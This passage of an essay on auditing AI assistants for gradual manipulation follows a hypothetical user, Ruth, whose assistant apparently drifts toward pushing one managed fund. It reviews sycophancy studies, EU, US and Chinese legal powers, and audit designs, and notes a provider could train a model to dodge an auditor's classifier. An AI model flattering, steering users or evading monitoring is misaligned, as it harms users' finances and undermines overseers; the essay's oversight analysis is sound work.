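A later study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) combined panel records with test accounts. Automated accounts replayed a real person's viewing history and then followed YouTube's recommendations, and the researchers compared what the accounts watched with what the person went on to watch. The accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people did. An auditor could try this with Ruth's first fifteen conversations. Test accounts would replay them and then ask neutral questions, so the auditor could see whether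 the assistant still focused on the managed fund and gave the alternatives little attention.

The same kind of panel would mostly work for studying AI assistants. A browser extension could save the chat and the web pages around it, and a monthly questionnaire could ask what people believed. The extension wouldn't capture the system prompt or the exact model version. Size is also a serious limit. If manipulation affected one user in 1,000, a panel of 1,181 would probably contain one or two cases, while a panel of 310,000 would contain about 310.

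### Where the studies agree, and what outsiders can't check

Different kinds of study show that averages obscure the people of most interest. A small fraction of heavy users produced much of the emotional content in ChatGPT, and a small fraction of viewers watched most of the extremist videos. Anthropic's rare severe conversations may also be concentrated among a few users, but nobody can tell from conversations sampled individually.

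In these studies, people also often liked the behaviour an auditor would worry about. This seems to be why OpenAI's flattering model did well in its A/B test. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more thumbs-ups than average. Ratings fell below average where users showed regret, but by then the harm had already happened. A provider that waits for bad ratings will therefore tend to find manipulation late.

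Some findings appear to conflict because the studies sampled different users and measured different things. Moore and colleagues studied people who reported harm, and counted ordinary encouragement as flattery. They report flattery in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one part of their paper and more than 80% in another. Anthropic looked only for severe distortion among users in general, and found it in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

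The conflict over trends is harder to resolve. Risky conversations became more common in Anthropic's rated chats during 2025, while most of OpenAI's heavy voice users showed no increase in emotional content in late 2024, but the companies, periods and measures all differ. Even basic usage figures don't fully agree. According to a Slashdot summary of the Chatterji study, long-term users' daily activity had levelled off by mid-2025, whereas the new accounts in OpenAI's 2026 sample were sending 50% more messages after six months. Newcomers may behave differently. But if the later average left out people who had stopped using ChatGPT, it could have risen without anyone sending more messages.

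An outsider would need the underlying records to sort this out, and the table shows who has them.

| Study | Followed people over time? | Evidence from outside the chats | Who can check the transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | No | None | Anthropic, while it keeps them |
| Phang and colleagues, heavy users | Yes, for three months | Survey answers from about 400 people | OpenAI, if it still has the original chats |
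| OpenAI, new accounts | Yes, for up to seven and a half months | None | OpenAI, except for chats it has since deleted |
| WildChat | Partly, by internet address | None | Anyone |
| Moore and colleagues | Histories available, but labelled message by message | Interviews and press investigations | The researchers and the donors |

Anthropic and OpenAI have published many of their classifier instructions, so anyone can run them on WildChat or on a donated history and see what they flag. But an outsider can't run them on the companies' own traffic, check the conversations behind a published rate, or find out whether the week Anthropic chose was typical. Outsiders also can't know which analyses the companies ran but didn't publish. Academics have worked on several of these studies, but as the companies' partners.

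OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which the public can download, covers July 2024 to September 2026 and describes where people use ChatGPT and how much of that use is for work. The published figures are totals from a sample of messages, and they can't show how many other people were having conversations like the ones in Altman's inbox in March 2025. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. They also advise caution about any percentage based on a model's labels, including their own, because people use euphemisms for suicide and a classifier can mistake role-play for a sincere statement.

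## What regulators can obtain, and designs that need no full archive

Some outsiders can obtain more than OpenAI and Anthropic choose to publish. Regulators in Europe, the United States and China can demand information from AI companies, and from January 2027 approved researchers in the EU will be able to request data about ChatGPT. These powers mostly affect who may read stored conversations. A few can force a provider to keep conversations, but none can recover those already deleted.

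The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so suppose for now that Ruth lives in Dublin.

### What the manipulation ban requires

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The AI system is on the market or in use.
2. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
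3. These distort someone's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link also has to connect the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

Ruth's assistant clearly meets the first condition. Under the guidelines, the second doesn't require anyone to have intended harm. The ban can apply even if a system learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from training on people's ratings. But the guidelines exempt manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider took appropriate precautions, and a provider would probably use this defence in Ruth's case. The regulator would then want to know whether the same drift appears in thousands of other histories, and what the provider had done to look for it.

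The third condition fits Ruth's case well. Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowledge of the available options and the risks and benefits of each. Between January and October, her assistant's answers stopped including most of this information. The facts in them may all have been accurate, but the guidelines cite consumer case law under which accurate information can still mislead because of how it is presented. However, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the guidelines leave out systems that appeal to emotion but are transparent and accurate. Whether Ruth's assistant was transparent depends on why it kept mentioning the fund.

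If the fund's annual cost is one percentage point higher than a tracker's, Ruth pays an extra £450 a year. The guidelines count financial loss as harm, and its severity depends partly on cumulative effects and the number of people affected. But the guidelines also require the effect to be significant for each individual. An assistant that nudged a million people into wasting £20 each, or £20 million in total, would probably escape the ban.

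To prove cause, a regulator only has to show that the effects are likely, based on existing research and what is known about the system's impact on real users. A good comparison of two model versions could therefore support a case without proving what changed Ruth's mind. The guidelines exclude outside causes that the provider could neither control nor foresee, so her brother-in-law's influence would certainly be an issue.

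Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines don't bind courts, and no authority seems to have publicly applied the ban to a chatbot yet.

### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office, part of the Commission, now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. National authorities would supervise Ruth's bank instead, because some financial institutions are exceptions, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

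The Office has separate powers over models and over the finished assistants. This matters because conversation logs belong to the assistant, not the model.

Its powers over models are better defined. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand access to source code, model weights (the numbers that training produces) and the hosting infrastructure, up to every level of access that employees have. The list doesn't mention users' conversations. An expert with this access could ask the model Ruth's thirty questions, with and without the remark about her colleague, but couldn't learn what the assistant had told Ruth.

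For finished assistants, the Office can request information and carry out inspections. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a company may ignore a "simple" request but risks a fine for a misleading reply, while under a formal decision it can also be fined for an incomplete one. Inspectors can visit premises and interview people. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that a draft of the 2026 amendment gave them access to a company's "premises, documents, employees and data". Stored logs are data in the ordinary sense, so if the final law keeps this wording, an inspection is probably the Office's most direct way to obtain Ruth's history.

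The Office sent its first requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set covered safety, including how companies monitor their models after public release, and the other covered copyright and training data. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies had received the safety requests and about twenty the copyright and training data requests, with OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She also said that current risks were mainly about cybersecurity. There is no public indication that the Office has requested any users' chats.

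The code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the Office a reason to ask about persuasion. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers, and mentions multi-turn conversations as a particular concern. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and the Office can ask them how they assessed the risk. It would receive risk assessments and test results, but a provider could write a good risk assessment without keeping any user's history.

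### Researchers and the Digital Services Act

The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with these duties, which include assessing risks to users' mental well-being and to elections.

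Article 40(12) gives researchers access to data that anyone can already see on the service, which is of little use here because Ruth's chats are private. Article 40(4) is more useful because it lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data to study risks to society. The Commission's 2025 rules on these requests give examples of what researchers may ask for, including individual engagement histories and A/B test results, both of which an auditor of persuasion would want.

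But it's unclear whether the right covers ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users are only part of its audience, and that many conversations never search the web. They compare Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not its messaging. They add that chat is arguably a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If the right covers only search, researchers might get the July conversation in which the assistant looked up the fund but not the January one in which it answered from memory, and they would again be unable to see the drift.

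The DSA also lets a company object that it doesn't have the data, so researchers can't get deleted logs. But Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is using the DSA's right to request data to study whether Google's AI-generated answers, called AI Overviews, take readers away from news sites.

The Commission has stronger powers than researchers. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems, working with the Irish regulator. Under Article 72 it can order access to databases and tell a company to retain documents. It has already used the retention power with a chatbot: in January 2026 it ordered X to keep internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. The order concerned sexualised images, not persuasion, but it shows that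 the Commission can stop a company from deleting records before proving anything.

The DSA will also require OpenAI to publish a searchable record of the adverts that ChatGPT now carries in Europe. An auditor could use it to check whether the owner of the managed fund in Ruth's case had paid to advertise. The record wouldn't show a commission on recommendations that nobody had labelled as adverts.

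### The United States and China

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm, especially to children. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies respond with written answers and documents, which could include statistics from logs, but the orders didn't call for a copy of everyone's conversations.

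A year later Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide probe whose targets include Anthropic and OpenAI. Its scope isn't public. When the FTC demands material in an investigation, it normally tells the company to suspend routine deletion of anything relevant, so this probe could eventually affect retention.

Washington State's HB 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bans companion chatbots from using manipulative techniques to keep minors in an emotional relationship. It wouldn't help Ruth, who is fifty-six and was asking about funds. It also creates no general right to inspect logs, so the state's attorney general or a family would have to sue and then ask for the logs, as the newspapers did.

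China's rules on human-like AI services have applied since 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft banned using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions, which is closer to a description of Ruth's year than anything else in these laws. It also required large services to file safety assessments with the authorities and to let users delete their chats. But the draft covered services that imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds, so it might not have covered an assistant that discusses tracker funds.

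| Power | Who can use it | What it reaches | Has anyone used it on a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, evaluating models | The AI Office | Documents, code, weights | Requests for information in August 2026; no evaluation announced |
| AI Act, supervising assistants, including the manipulation ban | The AI Office; national authorities for most other companies' systems | Staff, premises and probably stored logs | No public case |
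| DSA, Commission's own powers | The Commission, with national regulators | Databases and algorithms; it can also order retention | Retention order on Grok, January 2026 |
| DSA, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Non-public data about risks to society | Not on ChatGPT, whose duties start in January 2027 |
| FTC study orders | The FTC | Written answers and documents | Yes, seven companies in 2025 |
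| Washington's HB 2225 | The attorney general and private plaintiffs | Whatever a court orders | Not yet in force |
| China's human-like AI rules | Cyberspace regulators | Safety assessments, under the draft | In force since July 2026 |

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Amodei made the proposal in an essay about slowing AI development, so the evaluators will presumably focus mainly on new models and their safeguards. It is unclear whether they will see user logs.

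Evaluators working inside the company would be useful to an audit of persuasion even without logs. They can ask which experiments the company ran and notice when a launch check is missing, as the test for flattery was in April 2025. But these arrangements are voluntary pledges, and a contract that lets evaluators see a problem may still stop them from publishing it.

### A panel of volunteers

The powers above are strongest when a provider already has records to hand over. Several designs would give an auditor a usable record without keeping every user's conversations.

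The simplest design is to ask users, and it is the only one that records both what they believe and what they type. A provider or a university could invite users to join a panel, keep their whole histories for five years and pay them to answer a short questionnaire each month. If Ruth had joined in January, the auditor would have all thirty conversations and a monthly record of how much of her savings she wanted to invest. She might also have mentioned her brother-in-law.

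If manipulation reached one user in 1,000, a panel of 100,000 would include about 100 affected people. Ruth would almost certainly not be among them, since ChatGPT has 12,000 users for every place on the panel.

Volunteers also differ from other users. Those who distrust the assistant may stay away, and those who join may be more careful about what they write. The organisers can partly address this by inviting users at random and comparing those who accept with those who refuse on things the provider already counts, such as topics and chats per week. The auditor also has to trust that the provider treats panel members like everyone else, so it's better if the provider doesn't know who they are. Members can avoid being identified to the provider by downloading their own chats and sending them in, but they then can't supply the system prompt.

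### Account samples in a locked room

Statistics agencies already let researchers analyze tax and health records inside secure facilities. Researchers send in their programs or use a computer with no internet connection, and staff check every table before it leaves. A similar facility could hold the complete histories of one in every 1,000 ChatGPT users. That would be about 3 TB of text a year, which fits on a single hard drive.

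The sample would reveal the pattern in Ruth's year, because it would include 1.2 million linked histories that anyone with approval could revisit with a new question. Ruth herself would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included, so the sample can't settle her complaint.

The auditor has to trust the facility, and also has to be sure that the provider didn't choose the accounts. A public draw can take care of the second problem:

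1. The provider replaces each account number with a scrambled code and deposits the full list of codes with the auditor.
2. The auditor then publishes a random number that nobody could have predicted, such as one based on a lottery result.
3. A fixed formula combines that number with each code, and the accounts whose result ends in 000 form the sample.

Since the provider has to hand over its list before it knows the number, it can't leave out awkward accounts afterwards.

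People in the sample would have less privacy than everyone else, without having agreed to it. Keeping all the text inside the facility makes it harder for anyone to identify them from their chats, and the design requires no extra retention for the other 99.9% of users. Deleted chats are the hardest part, because keeping them overrides the choices of 1.2 million people, while dropping them leaves the sample with the bias that deletion causes. Scoring the deleted chats automatically and then erasing them seems a reasonable compromise.

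### Sending the classifier to the logs

An auditor can also give the provider a classifier instead of collecting the logs. The provider runs it over every stored history and returns only totals, such as how many users received answers that narrowed to one financial product during the year. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing already does something similar for misuse.

If Ruth's logs still exist and the classifier processes them in order, it would count her. The auditor wouldn't know that she had been counted, and couldn't tell whether she was one of the many false alarms. Someone would have to read a random sample of the flagged histories to check for false alarms, and if the provider's staff did it, they would be evaluating their own company.

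An auditor can check the totals by planting accounts. Suppose the auditor secretly opens 100 accounts during the year and steers each into an obvious drift. If the provider left 5% of accounts out of the scan at random, the chance of all 100 plants being counted would be about 0.6%. This check doesn't work if the provider can recognise the plants and makes sure to include them.

Providers will object that running outsiders' code is a security risk, but they can limit that risk by using machines with no outside connection. Auditors have a stronger objection, because a provider that has seen the classifier can train its next model to avoid whatever the classifier flags without making the model any less persuasive. Auditors can get around this by running a new classifier on last year's answers, which were written before the provider saw it, but only if the logs have been kept.

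### Scores without text

A provider could score each conversation while it still has the text, then delete the text and keep the scores. Ruth's falling scores would still show the drift long after a 30-day window had closed. They would show the colleague reappearing in July only if the provider had also scored the use of personal details.

If a provider keeps only manipulation scores and deletes the text, no one can re-score the conversations when the definition of manipulation changes. Suppose it scores false claims, threats and invented deadlines all year, and a court then decides that quietly omitting alternatives also counts as manipulation. The old scores don't show which users this happened to. If the provider also kept the text for a small random sample of accounts, an auditor could apply the new definition to those accounts, compare the results with the old scores, and estimate a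 rate for all users. The auditor still couldn't tell whether a particular user outside the sample had been manipulated in this way.

If the provider switches to a stricter classifier in August, every user's scores will jump that month even if the assistant hasn't changed. The provider should run the old and new classifiers side by side for a few weeks and record how their scores differ.

Here the auditor has to trust the provider almost completely, since nobody can check a score once the conversation behind it is gone. That trust would be more reasonable if an outsider graded a random sample of conversations each month before they are deleted. Some users will object, correctly, that the scores are still a profile of them. Scores for Ruth's financial advice reveal less than her own words, but the provider should still delete them eventually.

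### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics that limits how much they can reveal about any one person. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006. A method satisfies it if, for every possible set of results,

P(result with Ruth's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The Greek letter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 1, including Ruth's whole history can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, so somebody who sees the result learns little about whether she was there.

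To achieve this for a count, a program adds random noise before publishing it, enough to hide the largest change any one person could make. If an auditor wants a single count, such as how many users drifted, each person can change it by at most one. At ε = 1, the noise is typically one or two people, which barely affects a true count of 1.2 million.

The noise is a much bigger problem when the auditor wants to find a rare harm without knowing where to look. Suppose the auditor asks for a monthly count for each of 1,000 financial products, which makes 12,000 counts a year. Even if each user counts toward only one product a month, Ruth could affect twelve counts a year, so each count needs twelve times as much noise. About 200 of the 12,000 counts would then exceed 40 by chance. To expect no more than about one false lead, the auditor would have to ignore every count below roughly 100, and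 would miss forty people whom the assistant had steered into the same fund.

The provider can offer stronger protection by adding noise on each user's device, so the provider never receives an accurate score. Each device reports "drifted" or "didn't drift", and gives the wrong answer at random just over a quarter of the time. The auditor can correct for these errors on average, but with 1.2 billion users, the estimated number who drifted is still typically off by about 33,000.

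Repeated audits also weaken the protection. After ten yearly audits at ε = 1, the limit for someone whose data was included in all ten rises from 2.7 to about 22,000, which offers almost no protection.

This design is built to protect individuals, so it reveals nothing about Ruth. Unless the noise is added on her device, it also leaves her logs on the provider's servers, and the auditor has to trust the provider to compute the counts honestly. In small groups, the noise hides the worst cases. The solution is to apply differential privacy to the public tables and let vetted auditors see exact counts in a secure facility.

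### Waiting for an investigation

A provider could follow its usual deletion schedule until a regulator orders it to stop deleting the histories of a named person, a random sample of accounts, or everyone who asked about a topic. This respects users' choices better than any permanent archive, and the Grok order shows that European law already allows something like it.

A preservation order works badly for slow change because it comes only after someone suspects a problem. OpenAI took about three weeks to stop deleting text in 2025. At that pace, a company that deletes logs after 30 days would lose any that were more than about nine days old when the order was issued. If Ruth complained about her bank's chatbot at the end of December and a regulator acted the same day, the order might save her December conversation. It would protect all thirty chats if she had saved them in her ChatGPT history.

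A company might also delete records sooner if it expects an investigation. Published retention periods make that easier to spot, and destroying records after an order can bring penalties. But the auditor still has to trust the company's account of what had already expired. Storing scores as well would help, because an unusual trend in them could trigger the order months before anyone complained.

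### Records of versions and experiments

The last design keeps no user text. The provider stores every model version it releases, every system prompt, the dates each was in use, and the plan and results of every A/B test. If each version has a trillion weights of two bytes each, fifty versions a year take up 100 TB and cost about $25,000 a year to store. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to keep all the other records this design requires.

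With these records, an auditor could ask the July and September versions the same questions about investing and see whether the warnings got shorter in August. The records would also include any system prompt that favoured the fund and any experiment in which a less cautious version had raised sales. Of all the designs, this one gives the best evidence of cause, and it matches the AI Office's strongest power, access to models.

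It can't show what happened to Ruth. The answers she received depended on her messages and memory notes, which the auditor can rebuild only if she supplies a copy. It also can't reveal a kind of conversation that nobody thinks to test.

The auditor has to trust that the record of experiments is complete. Companies could register each test before it starts, as drug companies do with clinical trials, so that the auditor can see when a result hasn't been published. Companies will object that these records are their most valuable secrets, which is a fair reason to confine the records to a secure facility but a poor reason not to keep them.

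If a provider would accept only two of these designs, the best pair would be account samples and version records. The samples show which patterns reached real users, and the version records help explain why. Ruth's complaint would still depend on her own copy.

| Design | What it catches in Ruth's year | What it misses | Whom the auditor must trust | Can it answer a new question later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
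| Volunteer panel | The drift and her changing views, if she joined | People who don't volunteer | The panel's organisers | Yes |
| Account sample in a secure facility | The pattern, in people like her | Ruth, 999 times in 1,000 | The facility | Yes |
| Auditor's classifier inside the provider | Her drift, as one of a total | Expired logs, and the reason for each flag | The provider, with planted accounts as a check | Only while the logs last |
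| Scores without text | Fewer options and shorter warnings | Anything nobody scored | The provider | No |
| Differential privacy | Widespread drift | Ruth, and small groups | The provider, unless devices add the noise | Yes, at a cost in privacy, while the logs last |
| Preservation after an order | Whatever survives when deletion stops | Her January baseline, if the window is short | The provider | Yes, for what survives |
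| Versions and experiments | Whether an update or instruction changed the advice | Her own conversations and beliefs | The provider, with registered tests as a check | Yes, about the models |
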